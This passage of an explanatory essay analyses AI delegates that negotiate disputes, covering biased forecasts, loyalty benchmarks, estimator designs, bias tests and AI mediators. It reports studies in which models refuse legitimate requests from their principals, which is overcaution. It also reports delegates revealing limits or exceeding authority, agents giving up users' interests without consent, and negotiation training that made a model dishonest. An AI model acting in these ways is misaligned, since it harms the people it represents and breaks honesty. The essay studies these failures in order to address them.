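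The builder's dispute shows both effects. With accurate forecasts, the bargaining zone runs from $20,000 to $28,000. Assume the delegates settle at the midpoint of whatever zone their forecasts leave. Each principal chooses either an accurate delegate or one whose forecast leans $6,000 in that principal's favor. The table shows each principal's gain over going to trial, with the builder's gain first.

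| | Owner's delegate is accurate | Owner's delegate is biased |
|---|---|---|
| **Builder's delegate is accurate** | $4,000, $4,000 | $1,000, $7,000 |
| **Builder's delegate is biased** | $7,000, $1,000 | $0, $0 |

If only the builder's delegate is biased, it won't accept less than $26,000, so the two sides settle at $27,000. The owner therefore pays the builder $3,000 more than in the fair-minded settlement of $24,000. If both delegates are biased, no settlement is acceptable to both, and the case goes to trial.

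This is a game of *chicken*, named after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each principal wants to be the only one with a biased delegate. But a principal who knows that the other side has a biased delegate does better with an accurate one, because they get $1,000 instead of nothing.

If neither principal knows what the other will choose, the game has an equilibrium in which each picks a biased delegate three quarters of the time. At that rate, either kind of delegate earns its principal $1,750 on average. Each principal would earn $4,000 if both used accurate delegates, but in this equilibrium 56 per cent of their disputes go to trial.

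A smaller bias can produce a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better with a biased delegate whatever the other does, but both do worse than if neither had one. Suppose the bias is $3,000, so that two biased delegates still see a zone from $23,000 to $25,000 and can settle at $24,000. Assume also that such a narrow zone prolongs the talks, costing each side $1,000.

| | Owner's delegate is accurate | Owner's delegate is biased |
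|---|---|---|
| **Builder's delegate is accurate** | $4,000, $4,000 | $2,500, $5,500 |
| **Builder's delegate is biased** | $5,500, $2,500 | $3,000, $3,000 |

The builder earns more with a biased delegate than with an accurate one, whether the owner's delegate is accurate ($5,500 instead of $4,000) or biased ($3,000 instead of $2,500). The owner has the same incentives, so both choose biased delegates and end up with $3,000 each. If the longer talks cost nothing, two biased delegates would do as well as two accurate ones. If the talks cost each side more than $1,500, the game would become chicken again.

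A very large bias gains the builder nothing, because a builder's delegate that overestimates the award by more than $8,000 will reject even the most that an accurate owner's delegate would pay.

### Firmness without a false forecast

The builder can also get firmness by instructing an accurate delegate to hold out, but Schelling's argument suggests that this may be less convincing. The owner may expect the builder to relax the instruction once a trial looks likely, and so wait. A delegate that sincerely misreads the file won't relent, which makes it more credible. This helps only if the owner can tell that the belief is sincere. An accurate delegate can send the same messages as a biased one, so the owner would need other evidence, such as the model's record in earlier disputes. But a record could also make an accurate delegate credible, if it showed that the delegate keeps to its instructions.

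The builder would also rely on the forecast for other decisions, such as whether to sue and how much to spend on an expert witness. Inflating it to gain an advantage in the talks would distort those decisions too.

The two-by-two game also assumes that each principal chooses a delegate separately. If most people use the same few models, a developer that builds in a bias supplies it to both sides. The developer is then choosing between a pair of biased delegates and a pair of accurate ones, and the accurate pair does better in both tables.

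Evidence on tough AI negotiators doesn't make a strong case for stubbornness either. The Swedish journalist Colliander (2026) reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* that Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones. In *Project Swap*, agents told to be ruthless did better than those that also tried to get everyone a book they liked, but only by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither result settles whether stubbornness helps, because a negotiator can be warm and still refuse to move on price.

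### How loyal current delegates are

An accurate forecast does little for a principal if the delegate then concedes too much. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tested for this with buyers' delegates that knew the most their user would pay. It scored each deal from 0 to 1 by the buyer's share of the available gain. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a price of $98 scores 0.05.

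The delegates closed nearly every deal, but all four models tested scored at or near zero. Microsoft also compared each step with what a competent negotiator would have done. GPT-4.1 did poorly on both process and outcome in 95 per cent of the purchases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mostly followed a reasonable process but got poor prices in about 90 per cent. Explicit instructions to fight for the user raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 and hardly changed GPT-4.1's.

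These buyers didn't have to predict an uncertain award, so biased predictions can't explain their poor deals. Correcting a delegate's estimates is a separate problem from getting it to act on them.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) describes a broader test called SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which delegates negotiated matters such as refunds, medical bills and rental deposits. A delegate succeeded only if it reached the right outcome without accepting terms below its principal's limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information. In a tenth of the scenarios, the right outcome was to walk away because the other side would never offer enough.

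The other side followed fixed rules. If a delegate revealed the lowest amount its principal would accept, the other side offered that amount and stopped. The table compares two of the 17 AI models with three delegates that also followed fixed rules. In the last column, 0 means a deal at the principal's limit and 1 means the best deal a faithful delegate could get.

| Delegate | Succeeded | Reached a deal | Average gain |
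|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rules | 92% | 82% | 0.70 |
| Careful rules, but states its limit | 0% | 60% | 0.00 |
| Never concedes | 13% | 3% | 0.02 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best model | 75% | 82% | 0.32 |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B, one of the two worst | 6% | 44% | −0.01 |

Revealing the principal's limit in a single sentence was enough to wipe out the careful delegate's gain. The AI models often did this, in between 2 and 80 per cent of negotiations. In a dispute over an internet bill, the best model asked for $165 but mentioned that its client would file a complaint unless the two sides agreed on at least $145, and it got $145. Across all the models, 48 per cent of agreements involved a breach of at least one of the three duties, so counting only completed deals would have missed these failures.

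The exact rates probably don't apply to the best current delegates. Liu tested only models with openly available weights, mostly small ones, and turned off or limited their reasoning. The scripted opponent was also harsher than today's AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit the other side's limit even when they have learned it.

A delegate can also be too guarded. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models on PrincipalBench, where each model talked to its principal in one channel and to the other side in another. Giving in to the other side and refusing a legitimate request both counted as failures, or "harm". Nine models failed in less than 20 per cent of cases, while GPT-5-mini failed in 53.6 per cent, GPT-5 in 71.1 per cent and Qwen3.5-27B in 75.3 per cent.

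Those three models rarely leaked secrets. They mostly refused things they should have done, such as summarising the principal's own notes. Seven rules about protecting the principal reduced one model's failures from 25 to 12 per cent but didn't help these three. The rules also made one model mistake its principal for the opponent. In a separate test of 12 such requests, it wrongly refused nine. Labelling each message with who the model was talking to reduced the wrongful refusals to three.

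Li and Shi also tried several kinds of training, and found that improving either secrecy or the refusal rate made the other worse. They think this is a structural limit. Their tests give that some support, but they trained only small models with 8 billion parameters, and two AI judges disagreed about whether the best method had significantly reduced failures. Li works for Pine AI, a company that sells AI delegates for phone disputes.

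None of these three tests requires a delegate to forecast an uncertain verdict. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores how well calibrated a negotiator's beliefs are but, as Liu points out, its negotiators bargain for themselves. A delegate could pass all the loyalty tests and still tell the employee that she has a 55 per cent chance of winning.

### Separating the estimate from the bargaining

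One way to protect the forecast is to give it to a separate component, the *estimator*, which doesn't know whose side it is working for. A second component, the *bargainer*, then negotiates for the principal. In the builder's dispute, the process could work like this:

1. Software replaces the parties' names with neutral labels and removes the builder's instructions from the file.
2. The estimator reads the file and forecasts an average award of $24,000, along with the chances of higher and lower awards.
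3. The builder states what only the builder can know, such as being willing to give up $1,500 to avoid the risk of a trial. A fixed formula subtracts this and the $4,000 trial cost, which gives a limit of $18,500.
4. The bargainer asks for $32,000 and makes the best honest case for it. It can't change the forecast or the limit.
5. If new evidence appears, the estimator reads the evidence itself, without the bargainer's summary of it.

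The builder should see the forecast directly, because a bargainer that relays it could still present it in a flattering way.

Evidence supports only parts of this design. Using blind copies reduced models' favouritism toward the user, but the models sometimes overruled the copies, so step 3 uses a fixed formula to set the limit.

Liu tested a similar safeguard on one model, Qwen3.5-9B, by adding code that checked binding actions. The code stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it didn't check what the model said to the other side. The model therefore kept revealing its limit, and its overall success rate did not significantly improve. No published study appears to have tested the full design in a negotiation over a disputed claim.

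Keeping the estimator blind also takes more than changing the names. If every document comes from the builder's office, the estimator can guess who the client is. But if the documents' sources are hidden, the estimator can't tell when one party selected the file, and so can't give it less weight, as a sensible reader would. Labels such as "supplied by Party D" preserve that information without saying that Party D is the client, but they work best when both parties have supplied documents.

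The bargainer may also need to know more than its limit. If it knows only that the limit is $18,500, it may settle for $19,000 when it could have got $25,000. If it knows the full forecast, it can bargain better, but it also has more to leak. One compromise is to give it a higher limit at first, say $23,000, and make it ask the builder for permission to go lower. That limits what it can give away early on, although frequent requests would defeat much of the purpose of having a delegate.

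### What different rewards would teach

The estimator can be blind and still forecast badly. To train it, developers could use a *proper scoring rule*, a way of grading forecasts that gives the best average grade for reporting the true probability. A common one is the Brier score, which penalises a forecast *p* by (*p* − 1)² if the claimant wins and by *p*² if the claimant loses. If the true chance of winning is *q*, the average penalty is

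*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The developer can't change the first term on the right. The second is smallest when *p* equals *q*. In the employee's case, the average penalty is 0.2400 for a forecast of 40 per cent and 0.2625 for a forecast of 55 per cent. The difference is small, and the inflated forecast gets the better score in the 40 per cent of such cases that employees win, so the estimator has to train on many cases before accurate forecasts reliably score better.

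The choice of scoring rule also matters when forecasting sums of money. Squared error rewards forecasting the average award, while absolute error rewards forecasting the median. The employee's average award is $36,000, but her median award is $0 because she loses more often than she wins. An estimator trained on absolute error would learn to forecast $0, and a delegate that treated that forecast as the average award would accept almost any offer.

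Developers also cannot simply use the verdicts of past trials. In the earlier restaurant example, the careless restaurants settle, so an estimator that learned from trials would underrate the typical customer's claim. Having several judges decide a random sample of files would avoid this problem but would be expensive. No published study appears to have used scoring rules to train the estimator of a negotiating delegate.

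If the developer instead rewards the delegate for its deals, what it learns depends on how the developer counts failed talks. If failures count as zero, the builder's delegate learns to take $15,000 even though a trial would net $20,000. If the developer leaves failures out of the average, the delegate learns to hold out too long. Counting failures at their expected value in court fixes both problems. But in the game of chicken, a biased delegate still earns $7,000 against accurate opponents, while an accurate one earns $4,000. Training could therefore select for an inflated forecast, much as the market selects for optimistic lawyers in Bar-Gill's model.

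Training on negotiations can make a delegate tougher. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) argues that habits useful in an assistant, such as openness and eagerness to agree, make a delegate easy to exploit. The researchers trained small models on six kinds of negotiation and scheduling tasks using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. After training, buyers opened below their target price 78 per cent of the time, up from 3 per cent. This change in tactics doesn't show whether the models' forecasts also changed.

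Some evidence suggests that such training can damage honesty. Li and Shi quote Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.7, which was trained in business skills and resistance to hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Leaving the training out of Opus 4.8 restored honesty, but the model became easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals. Li and Shi see this as the same kind of trade-off they found in their own tests. The trade-off may instead result from training one model to do everything, which would be a reason to try separate components.

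*Loyal Agents* (2026) found that training for capability alone did not make models more loyal, because it didn't expose them to situations in which another party's interests conflict with the principal's. The paper's training goal combines completing the task with protecting the principal's information, so a model can't succeed by refusing everything.

Rewarding a delegate for user approval would probably harm its forecasts most. A user who settles never learns what the court would have awarded, so they can't reward the delegate for predicting it. They can only reward how the advice sounded at the time, and people tend to like hearing that they are right.

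A developer who tries to correct this by rewarding disagreement may make the delegate too pessimistic. If the builder's delegate forecasts $18,000 instead of $24,000, it will recommend any offer above $14,000, even though a trial would net $20,000 on average. This mistake is hard to notice because the case settles. A scoring rule penalises such pessimism just as much as flattery. In the employee's case, a forecast of 25 per cent receives the same average penalty as one of 55 per cent.

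### The lawyer's two duties

Lawyers already have to combine loyalty with accurate advice. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most US states have adopted in some form, describe a lawyer as a zealous advocate for the client. They also require candid advice, even when the client won't like it. The client decides whether to settle, and the lawyer has to give the client the information needed to make that decision.

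These rules require one person to do both jobs, and lawyers' forecasts still tend to be too optimistic. An AI delegate could assign the two duties to separate components, but a lawyer would find them hard to separate because they already know who the client is.

Candour also counts for less in some loyalty tests than it does for lawyers. Liu includes it among five duties from US agency law, along with loyalty, obedience, confidentiality and diligence, but leaves it out of the main success rate. Liu's candour measure covers only misreported offers, so it doesn't test whether the delegate gave an honest forecast.

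Some lawyers say that AI is already making candid advice harder to give. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys complain that it gives clients unrealistic expectations, supplies irrelevant or inaccurate case law and leads them to second-guess their counsel. AI may replace these attorneys' work, and clients were often too optimistic before they had it, but the attorneys are describing the kind of failed settlement that a biased delegate would cause.

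In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how AI agents should negotiate for people. According to Colliander's summary, Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while keeping the outcome reasonable. It was also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". One idea was for the user to sign a document stating the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment.

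Such a document could help the delegate hold firm. If the builder signed a limit of $26,000 that the delegate had no power to change, the owner would have more reason to believe the limit was real, though the builder could presumably sign a new one.

Pursuing a reasonable outcome for everyone could conflict with loyalty. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), reports that some cooperative agents in *Project Swap* knowingly accepted books their users ranked lower so that everyone would get one. Those agents were told to look after the whole group. A delegate that gave up the builder's money to benefit others, without the builder's consent, would be disloyal even if its forecast was perfect.

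## Outside checks on an AI delegate

A principal usually can't see how a developer trained a delegate or whether its estimator is really blind, but can still test the delegate's forecasts and read its messages.

### The role-swap test

Anyone who can run several copies of a delegate can keep the file fixed and change the side. Suppose a caterer sues a hotel for $60,000 over a cancelled conference. A tester could proceed like this:

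1. Put both sides' documents into one file, with a neutral description of the dispute.
2. Start fresh copies of the delegate with no memory of earlier conversations. Tell half of them that they act for the caterer and half that they act for the hotel, and keep every other instruction the same.
3. On each side, show half of the copies the caterer's documents first and the other half the hotel's documents first.
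4. Before any bargaining, ask each copy what the court will award on average and what settlement would be fair. Tell it that the other side won't see the answers and that only accuracy counts.
5. Ask blind copies the same questions.
6. Work out the prediction gap, the caterer side's average forecast minus the hotel side's.

The third step matters because a reader may give extra weight to whatever comes first or last. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), in which AI models acted out civil trials, notes that order effects are common in legal decision-making. Christian and Mazor varied both the side and the order, so they could separate a model's preference for the user from its preference for one position in the dispute, regardless of who held it.

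A tester can repeat the questions later in a negotiation by copying the conversation, asking the AI for its forecast in the copy and then discarding the copy, so that the questions can't influence the talks.

### How large a gap should cause concern

The figures in this table are invented. Assume that a trial would cost the caterer and the hotel $7,000 each.

| Average forecast of the award | Caterer's documents first | Hotel's documents first | Both orders |
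|---|---|---|---|
| Caterer's delegate | $37,000 | $33,000 | $35,000 |
| Blind copy | $31,000 | $27,000 | $29,000 |
| Hotel's delegate | $26,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 |

The two delegates' predictions differ by $11,000. That is less than the combined trial costs of $14,000, so the two sides can still settle, but only between $28,000 and $31,000. If both delegates agreed with the blind copy, they could settle anywhere from $22,000 to $36,000.

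A careless tester might show each delegate its own side's documents first. The gap would then appear to be $15,000, enough to close the zone, but $4,000 of it would come from the order of the documents.

Combined trial costs are a useful threshold, but a gap below them can still lead a principal to refuse a good offer. If the hotel offers $26,000, the caterer's delegate advises refusing because it expects a trial to net $28,000, although the blind copy's forecast implies only $22,000. The threshold also falls as the parties pay their trial costs, so a gap of $11,000 leaves no room for a settlement once each side has paid $2,000.

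Forecasts also vary from run to run. Suppose each delegate's forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $5,000. The gap between one forecast from a caterer's delegate and one from a hotel's delegate then has a standard deviation of about $7,100. With an average gap of $11,000, about a third of such pairs would disagree by more than $14,000. Without bias, only about 2 per cent would. With fifty runs on each side, a tester could measure the average gap to within about $2,000 for this file, but would need many different files to learn how the model behaves in general.

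The fairness judgments need a separate comparison. Trial costs don't set a threshold for them, because a delegate may think $40,000 is fair and still accept $28,000.

If the hotel uses another company's model, the caterer can't measure the actual gap, but it can compare its own delegate with a blind copy, which shows a $6,000 lean in this example. The blind copy may also be wrong. In the simulated trials, telling the AI judge to be formalist, highly empathetic or impatient affected the substance of its rulings, so a "neutral" forecast can depend on the kind of judge the prompt describes.

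### When the delegate has only one side's story

A delegate can pass the role-swap test and still mislead its client. Every copy in the test sees the full file, but a client usually gives a one-sided account, which can skew the forecast even of a delegate that favors neither side.

To measure this, a tester could give the caterer's delegate only the caterer's account. Suppose the delegate forecasts $44,000 from that account and $35,000 from the full file, while the blind copy forecasts $29,000. Relying on the account then adds $9,000 to the forecast and having a side adds $6,000, but the role-swap test detects only the $6,000.

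Testing an AI delegate for self-serving bias requires cases for which the tester has the full record. *DLawBench* uses court records, and a company could build a similar test from its own closed disputes. In a live dispute, the delegate can at least list the documents it hasn't seen and ask what the other side would say about each claim.

The American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* shows how hard it is to get a neutral estimate from one party. The association, which administers private arbitrations, designed the tool for commercial and construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. One party uploads the arguments and evidence for both sides, and the AI produces a nonbinding decision with reasons. The association trained it on past arbitration cases and awards, which should make its forecasts better than a general chatbot's.

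But the party that uploads the case also chooses which documents represent the opponent's side, and it can edit the AI's summary of the issues before the analysis is final. If the caterer presents a weak version of the hotel's defence, even a neutral reader will overrate the caterer's claim. This would matter less if both parties submitted their own documents, as they do in a real arbitration.

### What the principal can catch

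Principals can catch some mistakes themselves. The caterer knows whether $45,000 was a hope or a requirement, so they can correct a delegate that presents it as a final demand. They can also catch a misreported offer by reading the hotel's original messages. The delegate's summary isn't enough, because a delegate that misreports an offer will probably repeat the mistake there. Both kinds of mistake were common when Pan and colleagues gave delegates a simulated user.

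Review by the principal is a much weaker check on the forecast, because they may have the same bias. A caterer who expects to win $35,000 will find a forecast of $35,000 sensible and may not ask where it came from.

Review can bias even a delegate whose forecasts are right on average. Suppose the right answer is $29,000, and each forecast is independent and equally likely to be $25,000, $29,000 or $33,000. The caterer accepts $33,000 immediately but responds to anything lower with "look again", and then accepts the second answer. The forecasts the caterer accepts average about $30,300. A caterer who keeps asking until the forecast is $33,000 will eventually get it. In practice the effect could be larger, since models tend to shift toward an opinion that a user keeps pressing.

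Keeping the principal in charge may also lead to worse results. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites a study by Kehang Zhu and colleagues with more than 200 participants. People preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, but they got better results when the AI negotiated for them.

### What a delegate should show

A principal can judge an offer more easily if the delegate keeps its demand separate from its forecast. With the same invented numbers, the caterer might see this:

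| Item | What the delegate shows |
|---|---|
| Current demand | $45,000 |
| Blind copy's forecast of the award | $29,000 on average, with a one-in-five chance of nothing |
| Expected result of a trial after costs | $22,000 |
| Hotel's latest offer, in its own words | "We can pay $26,000 within ten days." |
| Main weaknesses | The contract may have allowed the cancellation. The caterer resold some of the food. |
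| Claims without documents | A phone call in which the hotel confirmed the date |

The last two rows prompt the caterer to consider evidence that it can miss when it is confident in its forecast. The caterer could also write down its own forecast before seeing the blind copy's, which would make a disagreement harder to overlook. Neither idea is certain to work, since listing weaknesses helped students in the motorcycle case but did not measurably help practising lawyers.

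There is little evidence on whether AI can prepare people for a dispute in this way. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) used a conflict between roommates to test an AI system that interviews people before they see a human mediator. Its two studies had only 38 and 22 participants, and measured how prepared people felt immediately afterwards but not how they negotiated.

### Keeping the weaknesses private

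A list of weaknesses would be very useful to the other side, and a court may not keep it private. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York (Rakoff, 2026) let prosecutors read about 31 documents that recorded Bradley Heppner's conversations with Claude. Heppner, who was facing fraud charges, had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence and later shared them with his lawyers.

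Heppner's lawyers relied on two protections. *Attorney–client privilege* covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice. Rakoff held that it didn't apply because Claude isn't a lawyer and the conversations weren't confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties. The *work product doctrine* covers material that lawyers, or people working for them, prepare for litigation. It didn't apply either, because Heppner had acted on his own initiative.

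Another federal court reached a different result in a civil case that same month. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* explains that a self-represented plaintiff in Michigan had used AI to work on her case. The court held that this did not waive work product protection, because AI platforms are "tools, not persons" and using one doesn't disclose anything to an opponent.

The two cases differ too much to give a caterer in a commercial dispute a clear answer. Having the caterer's lawyer direct the work would probably be safer. Rakoff suggested that Claude might have counted as the lawyer's agent if a lawyer had directed its use, but he didn't decide the point. A contract that stops the AI company from training on the conversations or disclosing them would also weaken one of the arguments used against Heppner. Without such protections, a principal may reasonably hesitate to ask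 for the list that could correct the forecast.

### A confidential intermediary

Negotiators also hide information that could help both sides if they shared it. If a buyer admits to needing a quick sale, the seller may raise the price. In 1985 Howard Raiffa proposed a solution called *post-settlement settlement*. The two sides first make a deal, then a neutral third party looks for a better one. Either side can reject the proposal and keep the original deal, so revealing a deadline is less risky than it was before they agreed on a price.

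Yang and Nyarko tested this in January 2026 with an AI intermediary. They had 344 people bargain in pairs over the sale of a web domain that a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small business owner wanted. One condition was an ordinary negotiation. In the other, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately for three minutes after the pair had agreed on a deal. GPT-4.1 hadn't seen the participants' confidential instructions, but they could share as much of them as they liked. A second AI agent used both interviews to write a revised deal, which took effect only if both people accepted it.

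Both people accepted in 65 of the 75 pairs analysed (87 per cent). In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair neither did. People whose pairs had the intermediary rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.90 in the ordinary negotiations, a difference of 0.74 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11). They also rated the deal as fairer (5.55 compared with 4.84), but their ratings of how clear it was and how easy it would be to carry out were not significantly higher.

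The AI kept the original price in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. It mostly added terms that the pairs had left out, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Every AI proposal contained terms other than price, while only 16 per cent of those pairs' original deals did.

Yang and Nyarko conclude that the intermediary routinely found deals that benefited at least one side without hurting the other. The acceptance rate makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because people may accept extra terms that look harmless. The study measured satisfaction, not what the terms were worth. People in the AI condition had also read beforehand that the system would look for "win-win improvements", and they had a conversation after negotiating that people in ordinary negotiations didn't have. Some of their extra satisfaction may have come from that description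 or from the attention they received.

The study does not test self-serving bias or impasse. Nobody had to forecast a court award, and the intermediary appeared only after a pair had agreed, so it couldn't help pairs that failed to agree. Disclosure was also fairly safe because the pair already had a deal. If the intermediary were used earlier, the caterer's delegate might exaggerate its forecast in the hope of a better proposal.

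### AI mediators in live disputes

A mediator joins while the two sides are still arguing, so it can try to prevent an impasse. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute with a buyer, played by GPT-4o, who said the seller had sent the wrong basketball jersey. The two sides argued about a refund, apologies and the bad reviews they had given each other. Some disputes had an AI mediator that ran on two versions of GPT-5, some had a human mediator recruited online, and some had no mediator.

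| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in impasse |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human | 50 | 58.0% |

The differences in impasse rates could easily be due to chance. If the true rates with and without an AI mediator were those in the table, a study would need about 800 disputes in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

The AI mediator seemed to calm people down. On a scale from 0 to 1, average negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before it intervened to 0.18 afterwards, while human mediators produced no significant drop. Another AI model rated the emotions, and its ratings agreed only moderately with people's. The AI mediator also suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. It may also have helped the two sides find more valuable deals when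 they cared about different things, but the evidence for this was weaker.

The human mediators were novices, so the study doesn't show that AI is better than a professional. It also provides little evidence about skewed forecasts, because the mediators knew both sides' priorities but there was no court award to estimate. Calming the parties may help less with two AI delegates, whose disagreement could come entirely from how they interpret the file. Their mediator would need to compare their forecasts and the evidence behind them.

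*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 real Chinese civil disputes, with AI models playing both the parties and the mediators. Legal experts compared simulated with human mediation in 20 disputes and saw no difference on most points. They preferred the simulated mediator's preliminary solution in half of the disputes and the human's in a tenth, but on awareness of fairness they preferred the human in a quarter and the simulation in a tenth. This suggests that AI mediators can draft sensible settlements, but simulated parties may accept proposals that real ones would reject.

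Evidence from real cases is only starting to become available. Pilots by the AI mediation company Dyspute.ai were just beginning to produce case data in 2026, according to the American Arbitration Association's *MedAItion*.

### One fairness rule and two estimates

Giving both delegates the same idea of fairness might seem to solve the problem. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, shows mathematically why it may not. In the model, a seller's agent and a buyer's agent each estimate what a product is worth to the buyer. The seller's agent must leave the buyer a share *η* of that value, and the buyer's agent must obtain at least a share *σ*. If their estimates are *m*ₛ and *m*ᵦ, they can trade only if

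(1 − *η*)*m*ₛ ≤ (1 − *σ*)*m*ᵦ.

If both rules specify the same share, the condition for a sale becomes *m*ₛ ≤ *m*ᵦ. The sale then fails whenever the seller's agent has the higher estimate, even though both agents are following the same rule honestly.

Suppose the product is equally likely to be worth $1,000 or $3,000, and both agents must leave the buyer 20 per cent. The seller's data indicate the higher value and are right 78 per cent of the time, while the buyer's data indicate the lower value and are right 72 per cent of the time. Xie uses these accuracy rates in one illustration.

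| What the agents know | Seller's estimate | Buyer's estimate | Seller's price | Buyer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows only its own data | $2,560 | $1,560 | $2,048 | $1,248 |
| Buyer also sees proof of the seller's data | $2,560 | $2,159 | $2,048 | $1,727 |
| Both see both sets of data | $2,159 | $2,159 | $1,727 | $1,727 |

The agents trade only in the last row. Proof that the seller's agent followed its rule would not change any of these numbers, though it would help if the buyer's agent was refusing because it suspected the seller of breaking the rule. Proof of what the seller knows can bring the estimates closer together. But if the buyer's agent demands 30 per cent and the seller's agent offers 20 per cent of the same estimate, no proof can make their rules compatible.

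The agents in this model disagree because they have different information, but biased readings of the same file would have the same effect. Suppose the caterer and the hotel both tell their delegates to settle at 80 per cent of the expected award. The caterer's delegate expects $35,000, so it won't take less than $28,000. The hotel's delegate expects $24,000, so it won't pay more than $19,200. The talks fail, even though both delegates would have accepted any settlement from $28,000 to $31,000 if they had compared it with the expected result of a trial, including costs. An auditor who checked only whether each delegate followed its instructions would approve both.

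A more useful certificate would show that a blind estimator produced the forecast from both sides' documents. It could reassure the hotel that the caterer's delegate wasn't bluffing, though it couldn't prove that the forecast was correct.

Xie also argues that verification can make principals less defensive. In one worked example, a seller that can't prove it has restrained its agent leaves the agent free to charge more, and the buyer demands at least 25 per cent of the value. If the seller can prove restraint, it restrains the agent and the buyer demands only 5 per cent. The example uses one set of numbers in a theoretical model, and nobody has tested the result with real principals. Sellers may also buy too little verification, because buyers receive part of the benefit.

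### When both sides use the same model

The caterer and the hotel may both choose the same popular model. The role-swap test then closely matches their actual negotiation, because the tester can run both delegates. Either principal could do the same. The hotel could give a copy of the model the shared documents, tell it to act for the caterer, and learn that it forecasts about $35,000. The hotel could then guess that the caterer's delegate will settle for $28,000, unless the caterer has privately instructed it otherwise. This might prevent an impasse, but it would also help the hotel pay as little as possible.

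One company would also hold both sides' secrets. It can keep the two conversations separate, but the principals depend on it to do so. Yang and Nyarko describe a legal debate about whether companies can owe their users this kind of loyalty. Critics say such loyalty conflicts with a company's duty to its shareholders, while defenders reply that the law already governs people who owe duties to several parties.

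A shared model can also make the same mistake for both sides. Suppose it doesn't account for a recent ruling that favours caterers, so every copy's forecast is $10,000 too low. The prediction gap is still $11,000, but the whole bargaining zone moves down by $10,000. The caterer will probably settle for about $10,000 less, and so will other caterers who use the model.

Xie makes a similar point about shared data, which can reduce disagreement between agents while causing them to make the same errors. A blind copy of the same model can't reveal these errors because it makes them too. A model from another company might reveal them if its developer trained it on different material. Comparing the forecasts with what judges decide in similar cases is more reliable.
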